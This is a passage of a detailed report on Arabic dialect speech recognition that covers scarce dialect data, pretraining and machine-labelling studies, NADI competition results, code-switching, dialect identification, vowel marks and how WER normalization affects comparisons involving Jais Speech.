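Recorded Arabic is plentiful, but transcripts of a known dialect are much rarer. *GigaSpeech 3* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a web collection that has roughly 25,000 hours of Arabic speech but no reliable labels for the speakers' countries. MASC, a collection of YouTube speech that Djanibekov and colleagues used, has 612 hours of transcribed training audio in MSA and 211 in Syrian, but only 8.6 in Moroccan, 6.2 in Palestinian and 4 in Kuwaiti.

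Two widely used datasets of Egyptian and Moroccan speech depend on YouTube videos, and so many had gone offline that Djanibekov and colleagues could get only about two hours of training audio from each. Combining datasets helps, but *Arab Voices* (2026), which puts 31 of them into one format with consistent metadata, still covers only 14 dialects. According to surveys it cites, dialectal Arabic datasets in general cover the less-studied varieties unevenly and label sub-dialects inconsistently.

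Data is scarce even for Emirati, the dialect of Jais Speech's home country. *ASR Models for Traditional Emirati Arabic* (2025) describes the traditional form of the dialect as underrepresented in speech recognition. For that paper, AlBlooki, Inui and Shehata, two of whom work at MBZUAI, built a collection from heritage broadcasts and literary sources.

Good new transcripts are expensive to produce. EchoNova, the company behind Sada-ASR, employs more than 100 transcribers from across the Arab world. Reviewers check their work, and professional writers handle the hardest cases. The company also secretly gives the same recording to several transcribers to see how much they agree.

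Haonan Li of IFM told The National that open data for Gulf dialects was limited. The data available for Morocco was largely in Darija, the country's main everyday Arabic, he said, and the region's other dialects had less. Li was probably talking about text for the Jais 3 language models, since he went on to discuss synthetic data. For the translated dialect conversations described in *Jais 3*, two models each wrote a version, and a third scored both versions for dialect accuracy, meaning and naturalness. Another synthetic set, of Arabic in Latin letters, covers four dialect groups, of which only Darija is Maghrebi.

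The Jais Team also found that ordinary filters can remove dialect text. Its list of offensive words matched parts of harmless words such as *zabūn* ("customer"), and correcting this recovered 76.4% of the dialect documents the list had removed. None of this shows which recordings IFM used to train Jais Speech.

### What untranscribed dialect speech can add

Dialect audio is easier to find than transcripts, and Djanibekov and colleagues, at MBZUAI and the Saudi telecoms company STC, tested how much a model can learn from the audio alone. They pretrained one version of ArTST, an Arabic encoder-decoder, on recordings and text that were almost all MSA, and another on MSA plus dialect material from 17 countries. During pretraining, the model learns regularities in speech and text, but the recordings are not paired with their transcripts. They then fine-tuned both versions on the same transcribed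 speech, first in MSA and then, for the dialect tests, in the dialect being tested.

The table gives the WER of each version. For the MSA test, both versions had help from a separate language model.

| Test | Pretrained on MSA | Pretrained on MSA and dialects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MGB-2, MSA broadcasts | 12.78% | 12.39% |
| MGB-3, Egyptian | 37.08% | 33.20% |
| MGB-5, Moroccan | 49.39% | 48.91% |
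| SADA, Saudi | 39.24% | 29.91% |
| MASC, Saudi | 27.40% | 27.33% |
| MASC, Kuwaiti | 50.29% | 46.24% |
| MASC, Iraqi | 31.10% | 34.64% |
| MASC, Syrian | 18.64% | 17.42% |
| MASC, Lebanese | 30.01% | 28.05% |
| MASC, Palestinian | 55.88% | 53.53% |
| MASC, Jordanian | 19.72% | 21.08% |
| MASC, Egyptian | 38.47% | 36.43% |
| MASC, Tunisian | 19.26% | 18.52% |
| MASC, Moroccan | 47.59% | 49.40% |

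Dialect pretraining improved recognition of most dialects without harming MSA, but the average gain over the ten MASC dialects was only about 0.6 points. The gain was larger when the models were fine-tuned on MSA alone and had seen no dialect transcripts. In that setting, the average error rate fell from about 55% to 49%, although Jordanian accounted for about two fifths of the improvement.

Djanibekov and colleagues say dialect pretraining hurt in some cases because there was too little pretraining audio. This could explain the result for Jordanian, which had only 26 hours in the main set of country-labelled recordings. It can't explain the result for Iraqi, which got 3.5 points worse despite having 816 hours, more than any other dialect.

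The team also fine-tuned a single model on 12 varieties together. Compared with separate models for each dialect, this cut the Kuwaiti error rate from 46.24% to 35.43% but raised the Egyptian rate from 36.43% to 45.17%. Training on neighbouring dialects can help when a dialect has little data. A model fine-tuned only on Saudi made far fewer errors on Kuwaiti (26.59%) than the model fine-tuned on Kuwaiti.

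For three dialects, Algerian, Sudanese and Yemeni, the team used no transcripts in fine-tuning and kept them for testing.

| Pretraining | Transcripts used for fine-tuning | Algerian | Sudanese | Yemeni |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSA | MSA broadcasts (MGB-2) | 73.18% | 69.20% | 41.64% |
| MSA and dialects | MSA broadcasts (MGB-2) | 70.82% | 69.31% | 39.45% |
| MSA and dialects | Broadcasts with more dialect (QASR) | 51.72% | 46.64% | 34.78% |
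| MSA and dialects | 12 varieties together | 45.20% | 40.69% | 33.08% |

The pretraining audio included between 48 and 116 hours of each of these dialects, but this made little difference. Training on transcripts from other dialects cut the Algerian and Sudanese error rates by more than 25 points. Some of that gain may come from similar recordings, since most of the 12-variety training set and all three tests come from MASC. But the broadcast transcripts also helped a great deal, so dialect transcripts probably help even when the recordings differ. The best model still got about 40% of Sudanese words wrong, so the claim that it covers Sudan is weakly supported.

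Dialect labels can also be wrong. Djanibekov and colleagues inspected the "Syrian" test recordings in MASC and found that the speech was MSA. This explains why nearly every model did well on them, including those fine-tuned on Moroccan or Iraqi. A developer could use this set to report a low error rate for Syria without testing any Syrian dialect. On the Syrian recordings that Khaled and colleagues used, Jais Speech made more errors than on any other variety except Lebanese.

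No source connects this study with Jais Speech. Neither the paper nor MBZUAI's August 2025 article about it mentions the model, and the announcement of Jais Speech doesn't mention the study. Both come from the same university, so IFM could have used the study's data or methods, but there is no evidence that it did.

### Letting a model write the transcripts

Liu and colleagues addressed the shortage more directly by having recognizers transcribe the audio. They chose Algerian, Egyptian, Iraqi, Saudi and Syrian, one from each of five broad dialect groups, and started with 60 hours of human-transcribed audio for each. They trained a labelling model for each dialect, ran it on web audio from channels they had matched to that dialect, and discarded unreliable results. For Saudi and Syrian, they also repeated the process four times, training a new model on the machine transcripts and using it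 to produce better ones. The final corpus has about 39,000 hours of audio, 130 times as much as the human-transcribed audio they started with.

A new model could copy the labelling model's mistakes. If the labelling model writes MSA *kathīr* for *ktīr*, thousands of hours of training data will contain the same substitution. But the final models made fewer errors than the labelling models on all five dialects, in tests on channels that the team had kept out of training. Their average WER was 23.86%, compared with 28.62% for the best outside system that covered all five. A single model for all the dialects, which had to identify the dialect itself, had a WER of 25.51%. Outside systems still did best on Iraqi and Syrian.

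Machine transcripts can replace a lot of human work if some good human transcripts already exist and someone has sorted the audio by dialect. For a dialect like Kuwaiti, with four transcribed hours in MASC, even the first 60 hours would be a large project. Liu and colleagues also warn that each of their country labels hides wide regional and social variation.

### Differences within a region and within a country

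In *ALMIEYAR*, Ghahroodi, Madkoor and colleagues (2026) tested 12 recognizers, not including Jais Speech, on 17 dialects from six families. They collected new recordings to make sure that no system had already trained on them. Members of each community chose pictures of local food, clothes, festivals and similar subjects, and native speakers from that community described them in their dialect. Speakers and local coordinators then corrected the transcripts.

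OpenAI's GPT-4o-transcribe had the lowest overall WER, at 34.9%. Its averages for the Levantine, Maghrebi and Gulf families were 33.6%, 34.9% and 36.4%, so the three regions look about equally difficult on average. WER varied much more between dialects within a family, by up to 16.8 points among the Maghrebi dialects (Algerian, Libyan, Moroccan and Tunisian) and up to 12.8 points among the Gulf dialects, which here include Yemeni.

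Those gaps may partly reflect individual voices. Ghahroodi and colleagues report collecting about 50 minutes of speech per dialect and also about 50 minutes per speaker, so some dialects may be represented by very few people. That might also explain why GPT-4o-transcribe did worst on Egyptian (49.7%), usually one of the better-resourced dialects. The team advises against drawing firm conclusions about single dialects where systems score similarly. The benchmark provides stronger evidence that averages for dialect families are unreliable than that any particular dialect is hard to recognize.

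Ghahroodi and colleagues found MSA substitutions among the weaker systems, but missing or wrong vowel letters and short grammatical elements were more common. This complicates the idea that recognizers mainly convert dialect into MSA.

For *Bulbul*, Ashraf, Alansari and colleagues (2026) recorded about 61 hours of 275 people from 11 countries reading sentences in their dialects, plus some 10 hours of formal Arabic in regional accents. They also distinguished dialects within countries, dividing the Saudi recordings into several regional varieties and the Yemeni ones into those of Sanaa and Taiz. Yemen has 19 hours and Sudan less than one, all from men.

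For seven of the countries, including Egypt, Morocco and Tunisia, the speakers read what Arabic speakers call the "white dialect", a neutral style that mixes in widely understood MSA and avoids very local words. This choice is reasonable because people speak this way in the media and with strangers. But a recognizer that does well on white Moroccan could still struggle with a conversation between two farmers in the Rif.

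An average WER can hide a failure in one country. A recognizer with a WER of 20% in 18 countries and 60% in the nineteenth would average about 22%, and its developer could still say that it covers 19. A good result for Morocco would also be weak evidence of accuracy in Tunisia. A call centre in Tunis would do better to have a Tunisian transcribe an hour of its calls and compare the transcript with Jais Speech's output.

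## Switching languages, naming the dialect and adding vowel marks

Callers to that centre in Tunis would probably mix French into their Arabic, and a company serving the whole region may not know which dialect the next caller speaks. IFM and Inception42 say that Jais Speech can handle mixed languages, identify the dialect and add vowel marks, but there appear to be no published scores for these functions. The announcement, as Gulf News, WAM and The National carried it, includes none. Khaled and colleagues reproduce only word error rates from the model card, and *Jais 3* has no speech tests.

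NADI (Nuanced Arabic Dialect Identification), a yearly competition in which research teams run their systems on the same test data, is the best public guide to how hard these tasks are. *NADI 2025* (Talafha, Toyin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first edition devoted to speech, in which eight teams made 100 valid submissions across dialect identification, speech recognition and vowel mark restoration. *NADI 2026* (Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues, 2026) reports on the next edition, which dropped vowel marks and added code-switching. Its test phase closed on 28 July, before the release of Jais Speech, and IFM did not enter a team.

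The table compares the best 2026 result in each task with the organizers' baseline. For the recognition tasks, the baseline was OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 without further training.

| Task | Best team | Result | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognition, very poor audio | Wifaq | 43.24% WER | 81.37% |
| Recognition, mixed dialects without labels | Salesteq | 44.22% WER | 57.91% |
| Recognition, Tunisian with French and English | Abjad AI | 14.41% WER | 88.60% |
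| Spoken dialect identification | Thakaa | 56.15% accuracy | 28.70% |
| Reading dialect text aloud | KAND CA (only entry) | 32.48% WER when a recognizer transcribed the result | 29.28% |
| Translating dialect speech into English | Sense | 14.19 BLEU (overlap with a human translation, out of 100) | 5.52 |
| Recognizing what a Tunisian speaker wants | Lynx | 75.73% accuracy | 13.35% |
| Extracting details from Tunisian requests | Aslema | 59.53% error rate | 100.36% |

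### English words in an Arabic sentence

Haonan Li of IFM gave Khaleej Times the example of someone who speaks Emirati Arabic, switches into English for a technical term and then returns to Arabic. Suppose an engineer in Abu Dhabi says *lāzim nsawwī backup gabl il-ijtimāʿ*, "we have to make a backup before the meeting". A recognizer could write the English word in any of these ways:

| Treatment | What appears in the transcript |
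| --- | --- |
| Latin script | backup |
| Arabic letters | باك أب (*bāk ab*) |
| Arabic translation | نسخة احتياطية (*nuskha iḥtiyāṭiyya*, "reserve copy") |

According to IFM and Inception42, Jais Speech produces the Latin form, which is the easiest to search for and the least ambiguous for a language model that has to act on the transcript. The ordinary Arabic alphabet has no *p*, so the version in Arabic letters ends in a *b*, and writers will split or spell it in different ways. The translation reads well in formal minutes but doesn't record the engineer's actual words.

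To write a foreign word in its own script, a recognizer must have learned the language's spelling as well as its alphabet. *An Audio-Grounded Pronunciation Benchmark for Levantine Arabic* (Sapirstein, Mattar and colleagues, 2026) includes a Lebanese speaker who mentions *selle d'agneau*, saddle of lamb, in an otherwise Arabic sentence. The speaker pronounces it roughly *sel danyō*. A recognizer that had learned Latin letters but no French could not derive the correct spelling from that sound.

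Some words also have no obvious original script. Arabic speakers have written *bank* in Arabic letters for generations, and it would look odd in Latin ones. Someone who says *sayyavt il-file* ("I saved the file") is using the English verb "save" in an Arabic verb pattern with an Arabic ending. IFM and Inception42 haven't published a rule for these cases. They also mention languages "such as" English and French, so others may be included. An article from MBZUAI lists Spanish among the languages that Arabic speakers mix with Arabic.

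With many recognizers, the user is supposed to choose a language before transcription starts, which works badly for speech that mixes languages. Cohere Labs, Cohere's research arm, says its own Arabic model works best in a single language chosen in advance, doesn't detect the language automatically, and shows "inconsistent performance on code-switched audio". Jais Speech also has a language setting, which Khaled and colleagues set to Arabic for their test, but they don't report how often the model then kept English words in Latin letters.

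Cohere's limitation seems to come more from training than from the model's design, because a retrained version of the same model won NADI's code-switching task. The test had 2,123 segments, about an hour and 50 minutes in all, from Tunisian talks and podcasts with frequent French and English. The winning team, Abjad AI, retrained the model on the organizers' Tunisian recordings, synthetic Tunisian speech, and nine hours each of French and English read speech, then averaged the parameters of five versions.

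Two other teams finished within 0.12 points of Abjad AI using quite different methods. One of them, Itgan, used only the competition's data and trained small add-on modules for Whisper, equal to 3.6% of the model's parameters. NAMAA, which placed fifth, had to switch off a setting that restricted its version of Whisper to Arabic script, and it duplicated every training example that contained Latin letters. KAND CA tried to correct its mixed-language transcripts with a 4-billion-parameter language model, but this raised the error rate by 5.9 points.

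The 14% error rate is not directly comparable to the 44% for mixed dialects, because the recordings differ and the teams had Tunisian training data close to the test. The score also pools all words, so a system could do well on the Arabic and still misspell much of the French. It also depends on how the human transcribers wrote foreign words. In the Lebanese test of Khaled and colleagues, Microsoft's recognizer was marked wrong on 44 words because it wrote the English "so" in Latin letters and the reference transcript did not. A fair test of the announced feature would count the foreign words separately and record the script of each one.

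### Which dialect is it?

A dialect identifier assigns a recording to one of a fixed set of labels, and the choice of labels largely determines how hard the task is. Country labels are finer than regional ones such as Gulf, Levantine and Maghrebi, but dialects often cross national borders. People in Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria, speak much like their Iraqi neighbours, so a system that labels one of them "Iraqi" has roughly identified the dialect even though the country is wrong. The International Organization for Standardization lists 28 varieties of Arabic, and Sullivan and colleagues note that even this understates the variation between cities and between town and countryside.

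IFM and Inception42 don't say which dialect labels Jais Speech uses. The label "Gulf" may be enough for a customer to choose a suitable human agent for a caller, but the customer would need narrower labels to check whether the recognizer works as well for Omanis as for Kuwaitis.

In a common design, the identifier uses the same kind of encoder as a recognizer. If the encoder turns a recording *x* into vectors *h*₁ to *h*_T, the system averages them and computes a probability for each dialect *k*:

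$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t, \qquad p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,w_k \cdot \bar{h} + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{\,w_j \cdot \bar{h} + b_j}}$$

Training sets the weights *w* and *b* for each dialect and usually also adjusts the encoder. Elleuch, Saidi and colleagues (2025) took first place in that year's identification task with a Whisper encoder fine-tuned on the recordings and altered copies of them (*ELYADATA & LIA at NADI 2025*).

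The probabilities always add up to 1, so the system names a dialect even when the recording contains no evidence of which dialect it is. If a caller says only *naʿam, shukran* ("yes, thank you"), the words could come from anywhere in the Arab world. Formal speech causes the same problem even in longer recordings, because the speaker replaces the everyday words that differ most between dialects. Some accent usually remains, though. Egyptians, for example, tend to pronounce *jīm* as *g* even when they speak MSA.

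People also mix the two styles within a sentence. A Syrian speaker in Sapirstein and colleagues' collection asks how badly the crisis has affected the country's economy. The speaker pronounces the letter *qāf* as a glottal stop in the everyday word *ʾaddēsh* ("how much") and as a *q* in the formal word *iqtiṣād* ("economy"). A clip that started a second later would miss *ʾaddēsh*, the clearer cue to the dialect.

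The NADI 2026 results suggest that dialect identifiers also learn features of recordings that are unrelated to dialect. The organizers' baseline correctly identified 81.19% of recordings that resembled its training data, but only 28.70% of the competition's new recordings. These came from 18 cities in six countries, and the teams knew only that the countries were among a list of 20. If most of the Kuwaiti speech in a training set comes from one television channel, a model can learn to associate the sound of that channel's studio with Kuwaiti, and then fail to recognize the dialect in a phone call from Kuwait.

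Thakaa's winning system got just over half of the new recordings right. It relied mainly on sound but gave some weight to automatic transcripts, and three of the top five teams combined sound and text. Transcripts help because a single word, such as Moroccan *dāba* ("now"), can be strong evidence of the dialect. They help less if the recognizer has replaced dialect words with MSA.

Another team, AI Elites, chose between versions of its model by testing them on recordings from outside its training sources. It reached 52.51%, while Abjad AI, which started from the same Cohere recognizer and training collection, reached 41.57%. The two systems also differed in other ways, so the selection method may explain only part of the gap. Sullivan and colleagues concede that the task may have been too difficult and suggest telling future teams which dialects to expect. Still, to interpret an accuracy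 figure for a dialect identifier, including any future figure for Jais Speech, readers need to know whether the test recordings came from the same sources as the training data.

### Does identifying the dialect improve the transcript?

A developer can use a dialect label to choose a recognizer. VoxArabica, a demonstration system from 2023, combined a separate dialect identification model with speech recognition when most Arabic recognizers handled either MSA or a single dialect. In a full version of this approach, the identification model sends audio in each dialect to a recognizer for that dialect.

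Mistakes by the classifier can cancel the benefit. Let *a* be the classifier's accuracy, *m* the WER of a recognizer on its own dialect, *u* its WER on audio that the classifier has sent to it by mistake, and *g* the WER of one general model. Ignoring differences in clip length, routing gives a lower error rate when

$$a\,m + (1-a)\,u < g, \quad\text{or}\quad a > \frac{u-g}{u-m}$$

With invented values of 30% for *m*, 50% for *u* and 38% for *g*, the classifier would have to be right more than 60% of the time, which is more than Thakaa achieved. In practice, confusing two neighbouring dialects may do little harm, judging by the results of Djanibekov and colleagues' Saudi model on Kuwaiti.

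Alternatively, a single model can both identify the dialect and transcribe the speech. It can output a dialect label as its first token, followed by the transcript. The label then influences the transcript, but the decoder can still use the audio and what it has learned about every other dialect. IFM and Inception42 present dialect identification as a function of Jais Speech, which would fit this design, but the announcement doesn't rule out a separate classifier in the accompanying software.

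Explicitly identifying the dialect has done little for recognition so far. In NADI's mixed-dialect task, where the organizers withheld country labels, Sullivan and colleagues were surprised that no team built dialect identification into its system. NAMAA came second, 0.43 points behind the winner, using Cohere's Arabic model unmodified. Teams did have country labels in the task with poor audio. Sabaa found that a separate add-on module for each dialect beat a shared one, but the team finished eighth of nine. The winner, Wifaq, made no special use of the labels. These teams also differed in many other ways, and Sullivan and colleagues call for a direct comparison.

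The dialect label can be useful even if it doesn't make the transcript more accurate. A company could use it to find out which callers its recognizer transcribes poorly, or a researcher could use it to sort a large archive. Speakers might object to some other uses, and Sullivan and colleagues name surveillance as one risk of better dialect processing.

### Vowel marks from sound

Arabic vowel marks show doubled consonants as well as short vowels. Without them, the Levantine spelling بقدر (*b-q-d-r*) can stand for *baqdir* (بَقْدِر), "I can", or *biqaddir* (بِقَدِّر), "I estimate". Software that has only the text must rely on the surrounding words to tell which is meant, which is impossible when someone answers a question with this word alone. In a recording, a listener can hear that the *d* is short in *baqdir* and long in *biqaddir*, and that the vowels differ.

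Vowel marks help language learners, as well as speech synthesizers, which otherwise have to infer the vowels. A developer can add the marks after transcription with a program that uses only the text, or train the recognizer to write them from the sound. Nacar (2026), in *Cohere-ar-tashkeel*, fine-tuned Cohere's Arabic recognizer to do this. He warns that the letters and marks can become less accurate together on noisy recordings. The announcement doesn't specify which method Jais Speech uses. Khaled and colleagues removed all such marks before scoring their private test, so its results don't measure how well Jais Speech adds them.

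Sapirstein and colleagues tested how accurately tools can add vowel marks from text alone. Their collection has 1,300 utterances, a little over two hours of speech, from five Levantine varieties, with marks that follow the pronunciation in each recording. Three tools designed for MSA got 24% to 27% of the marks wrong. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, with instructions about Levantine, got 11.6% wrong, compared with 15.0% for GPT 5.5 and 18.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. Levanti, a small program built for Levantine, had an error rate of 7.8%. However, it had also produced the first draft of the marks for 780 of the utterances, which human annotators then corrected, so its score isn't independent.

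The MSA tools mostly failed by adding grammatical endings that the speakers hadn't pronounced. For example, they turned *yiʿrif* ("he knows") into something closer to MSA *yaʿrifu*. If Jais Speech passes its transcripts to a text-only tool, the vowel marks could have the same kind of error even when every letter of the transcript is right.

Working from sound should avoid them, but the same study found no advantage to it in a related task. Sapirstein and colleagues asked two models to write each recording phonetically in Latin letters, with all its vowels. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 20.5% of the characters wrong and OpenAI's GPT-Audio 24.9%. When the models first wrote ordinary Arabic text and Gemini then converted it into phonetic spelling, the rates fell to 18.9% and 23.3%. The conversion had an error rate of 13.0% when it started from a correct human transcript.

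The two-step method did slightly better, even though its second step had no access to the recording. This may be partly because the models sometimes reverted to Arabic script when working directly from audio, which the scoring treated as completely wrong. Phonetic spelling is also a more unusual request than vowel marks, and the study didn't test adding vowel marks with audio as a guide. The result shows that two general-purpose models made poor use of the vowels in the recording, but a recognizer trained for the purpose, like Nacar's, might do better.

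Scoring any such system is difficult because the dialects have no agreed vowelling. Sapirstein and colleagues had a second native speaker of Palestinian Arabic mark 150 of the utterances again, with the consonants already in place. The two sets of marks agreed on 93.2% of 7,290 letters. Most disagreements were about whether to mark a vowel, and the next most common were about whether a consonant was doubled, as in *bas* or *bass* ("but"). A system that matched one annotator perfectly would therefore still lose several points when scored against the other. Speakers in the same community can also pronounce a word in more than one way, so the team marked what it heard in each recording, even when this gave the same spelling different marks.

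Even complete vowel marks don't record every difference in pronunciation. In the Levant, townspeople say "I can" as *baʾdir*, villagers as *bakdir* and Bedouin as *bagdir*, but all three are written بَقْدِر.

IFM and Inception42 haven't explained whether the vowel marks in Jais Speech follow the speaker's pronunciation or MSA grammar. A Kuwaiti says *kitabt* for "I wrote", while the MSA form is *katabtu*, and both are written with the same four letters, كتبت. Marking the Kuwaiti pronunciation would be useful for linguistics or speech synthesis. MSA marks would suit a formal document, but they would show vowels the speaker didn't pronounce.

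## How errors in an Arabic transcript are counted

A scoring program that ignores vowel marks treats Kuwaiti *kitabt* and MSA *katabtu* as the same word, because they share a spelling. Other words have one pronunciation but two spellings. The Lebanese word for "a lot" is *ktīr*, from MSA *kathīr*. Some people write it with a *t*, as they say it (كتير), and others keep the *th* of the MSA spelling (كثير). If the reference transcript has كتير and the recognizer writes كثير, one letter of four counts as wrong, for a CER of 25%, and the whole word counts as wrong in WER.

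*Unified Guidelines and Resources for Arabic Dialect Orthography* (Habash, Eryani and colleagues) reports 27 online spellings of one Egyptian word, *mabiʾulhāsh* ("he doesn't say it"). For instance, writers choose whether to attach *ma* to the verb and whether to write the glottal stop as it sounds or with the *qāf* it came from. The most common spelling had about 26,000 Google results, and the next had about 13,000.

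Differences in spacing can also count as errors. *Multi-Reference WER for Evaluating ASR for Languages with No Orthographic Rules* (Ali, Magdy and colleagues, 2015) lists four valid ways to write Egyptian *makansh* ("he was not"), one of which splits it in two. If the reference has ماكانش and the recognizer writes ما كانش, the program counts a substitution and an insertion, which makes two errors for a one-word reference even though every letter is correct.

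### What normalization forgives

Before scoring, testers usually apply a set of rewriting rules to both the output and the reference. These are the common ones:

| Step | Example | What it forgives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove punctuation | نعم، → نعم | Missing or different commas and question marks |
| Remove diacritics | كَتَب → كتب | Vowel marks that only one text has, and also wrong ones |
| Remove *tatweel* | كتـــاب → كتاب | A decorative line that stretches a word |
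| Merge the forms of alif | أنا → انا | Leaving the hamza (the sign for a glottal stop) off an alif |
| Simplify other hamzas | مسؤول → مسوول | Different ways of writing a glottal stop inside a word |
| Merge final *alif maqṣūra* with *yāʾ* | على → علي | Adding or omitting two dots, but "on" becomes identical to the name Ali |
| Merge final *tāʾ marbūṭa* with *hāʾ* | مدرسة → مدرسه | Two more dots, but "school" becomes identical to "his teacher" |
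| Convert digits | ٢٥ → 25 | Eastern or Western number shapes |

Testers don't all use the same list. Ghahroodi and colleagues and *Arab Voices* apply both rules for final letters, while Khaled and colleagues keep *alif maqṣūra* and *yāʾ* apart. *Benchmarking Commercial ASR Systems on Code-Switching Speech* (2026) leaves out the rules for hamza, *tāʾ marbūṭa*, diacritics and digits to compare what each service delivers. That is reasonable for a customer who will use the raw text, but it produces higher error rates than the other lists would.

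*How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* goes furthest in the other direction and deletes everything except Arabic letters, digits and spaces. This removes English words in Latin script from both the reference and the recognizer's output, so a recognizer could miss every one of them without penalty. But if the reference has "backup" in Arabic letters and the recognizer writes it in Latin letters, the word counts as missing.

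Sapirstein and colleagues measured the effect of normalization by scoring nine recognizers twice on their Levantine recordings. Their strict scoring removes only punctuation and extra spaces, while their lenient scoring also merges letter variants and removes diacritics. Lenient scoring lowered the WER of seven recognizers by 4 to 6 points. It lowered the WER of Whisper-Levantine, a version of OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 fine-tuned on Levantine speech, by 15 points, from 53.9% to 38.9%. This model never writes several of the variants, such as alif with a hamza, so every word that contains one of them is an error under strict scoring.

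The original Whisper large-v3 went from 44.6% to 39.3%. The two versions were about level under lenient scoring, but the strict scores alone would suggest that training on Levantine speech had made the model much worse. The Levantine version had a clearly better CER under both kinds of scoring, which is a good reason to report CER as well. Another reason, given by Ghahroodi and colleagues, is that Arabic attaches short words such as "and" and "to" to the word that follows, so one wrong letter in وبالبيت ("and at home") makes the whole phrase count as an error in WER.

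None of the steps in the table would count كتير and كثير as the same. As an experiment, Khaled and colleagues treated three pairs of letters as equal to cover such differences. With this rule, Sada-ASR's gap behind Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 on Lebanese shrank from 1.91 points to 0.51, which is small enough to be chance. The rule is too lenient for routine use because it would also accept *thamar* ("fruit") for *tamr* ("dates").

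### Agreeing on one spelling

Transcribers could instead follow a common convention. The best known is Conventional Orthography for Dialectal Arabic (CODA), which gives each dialect word one spelling. Nizar Habash and colleagues proposed it for Egyptian in 2012, and it was later extended to the dialects of 28 cities, from Rabat to Muscat. Under the current rules, in CAMeL Guidelines' *CODA*, writers keep the dialect's own words, endings and word order. But they use the MSA letter for a root consonant that has shifted from MSA in one of the regular ways the rules list. For example, "eighth" is *tāmin* in Jeddah, but CODA spells it with the *th* of MSA *thāmin*.

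The same rule applies to *ktīr*. Habash and colleagues list the Beirut pronunciation with a *t* but spell the word كثير, as Sada-ASR does. Sada-ASR wrote كثير for كتير 265 times, and these counted as errors only because EchoNova's transcribers spell the word as it sounds. If the references followed CODA, Microsoft's system would be marked wrong on those words instead, and Sada-ASR might score better on Lebanese with the same output. These cases are also weak evidence that Sada-ASR turns Lebanese into MSA, because a Lebanese reader can read كثير aloud as *ktīr*. Its use of MSA *naḥnu* for *niḥna* ("we") is stronger evidence, since CODA would keep the dialect word.

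A practical weakness of CODA is that most people don't write this way. It separates *ma* from the verb, so it spells "he doesn't say it" as two words, ما بيقولهاش, which was the second most common version in the Google search. The most common version, مبيقولهاش, would score two errors out of two words against a CODA reference. Habash and colleagues cite a finding that close to 24% of Egyptian words depart from CODA's spelling. A recognizer trained on ordinary transcripts would need either retraining or a program that converts its output to CODA before scoring.

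### Accepting several spellings

Ali and colleagues left the spelling free and collected more references. They had five people transcribe each clip of Egyptian and North African speech from Al Jazeera, and counted a recognized word as correct (C) if any of the five had written it in that position. A substitution (S) is a word that matches none of the references aligned with it. An insertion (I) is a word with no counterpart in any of them, and a deletion (D) counts only if all five transcribers wrote something there. The multi-reference WER is then

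$$\text{MR-WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{S + D + C}$$

The recognizer's WER on Egyptian speech averaged 71.4% against single references and 39.7% against all five together. On North African speech, it fell from about 80% to 45.9%. The transcribers had disagreed widely. When Ali and colleagues scored their transcripts against each other, the median WER was 59% for Egyptian and 78.5% for North African, and only about 2% matched exactly.

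With five reference transcripts, a recognizer can get credit for matching one transcriber's mistake. Ali and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation and required at least two transcribers to agree on a word. The error rates rose to 50.7% and 56.7%, still far below those for single references.

But they applied no normalization, so some of the improvement came from differences that simple rules would have removed. *Speech Recognition Challenge in the Wild* (2017), which describes a later competition on Egyptian web video, reports a much smaller effect. After normalization, using four references lowered the baseline system's WER from 63.2% to 58.0%. Its transcribers disagreed on only about 13% of words, so the smaller gain may reflect both normalization and more consistent transcription.

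Paying four or five people to transcribe everything is expensive. *WERd* (2017) describes a cheaper method that collects spelling variants from Twitter and accepts them as matches for a single reference. In one comparison, a recognizer's error rate was 46.2% by ordinary WER, 34.3% with the Twitter variants and 25.3% against five references. The rate against five references was lower partly because some transcribers wrote names such as "BBC" in Latin letters and others in Arabic letters, so either version could match.

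### Numbers, foreign words and loops

Differences in how numbers are written can raise the error rate as much as differences in spelling. If someone says *khamsa w-ʿishrīn* ("twenty-five"), which is two words in Arabic script, and the recognizer writes "25", the program counts one substitution and one deletion, a WER of 100%. The CER is also 100%, because none of the ten letters matches.

EchoNova's test contains many such cases. Microsoft's system wrote digits in 9.23% of the clips where the reference had none, and Sada-ASR never did. Over the whole test, Sada-ASR's WER was 1.83 points lower than Microsoft's. When Khaled and colleagues looked only at clips with no digits, number words or Latin script in the reference or in either output, the lead shrank to 0.74 points. On MSA it fell from 1.38 points to 0.23. Some of the lead that disappeared may reflect a real difference in accuracy, because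 clips with numbers and English words could be harder to recognize, but much of the original lead probably comes from how the two systems write numbers and English words.

Hesitation fillers such as "mm" have a similar effect. In 66 places in the Lebanese clips, Microsoft's system wrote "mm" with a different number of letters from the reference, and each counted as a wrong word. When Khaled and colleagues also removed fillers from the restricted clips, Sada-ASR's overall lead fell again, to 0.49 points.

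This comparison covered only Microsoft's system, so it is unknown how much of Jais Speech's error rate comes from such conventions. Jais Speech could be marked wrong for keeping English and French words in Latin script, as Microsoft's system was with the word "so".

Repetition loops can distort a score even more. One loop of 1,000 words would add 10 points to the WER of a test with 10,000 reference words. Khaled and colleagues limited the damage by cutting any phrase of one to three words that occurred more than ten times in a row down to ten copies. Four systems' scores changed:

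| System | WER before cutting | WER after cutting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 19.95% | 16.13% |
| OpenAI Whisper large-v3 | 28.94% | 26.57% |
| Jais Speech | 16.53% | 16.41% |
| Cohere Transcribe Arabic | 29.12% | 29.11% |

The cut reversed the order of two close competitors. Jais Speech was 3.4 points better than Gemini before it and 0.3 points worse after it. The later figure is more useful to a developer who can easily detect loops, but the earlier one is more useful for a product whose users read the transcripts unfiltered, because they will see the loops.

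The online services had another advantage. When a service returned a transcript of more than 50 words that was over five times as long as the reference, Khaled and colleagues resubmitted the clip, up to three times, and kept the first normal result. A customer couldn't apply this rule, because it requires a reference transcript.

Ghahroodi and colleagues report the match error rate alongside WER. It divides the number of errors by the total number of correct words, substitutions, deletions and insertions. This rate can't exceed 100%, so a single loop of repeated words raises the overall figure less than it raises WER.

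### When formal Arabic replaces dialect

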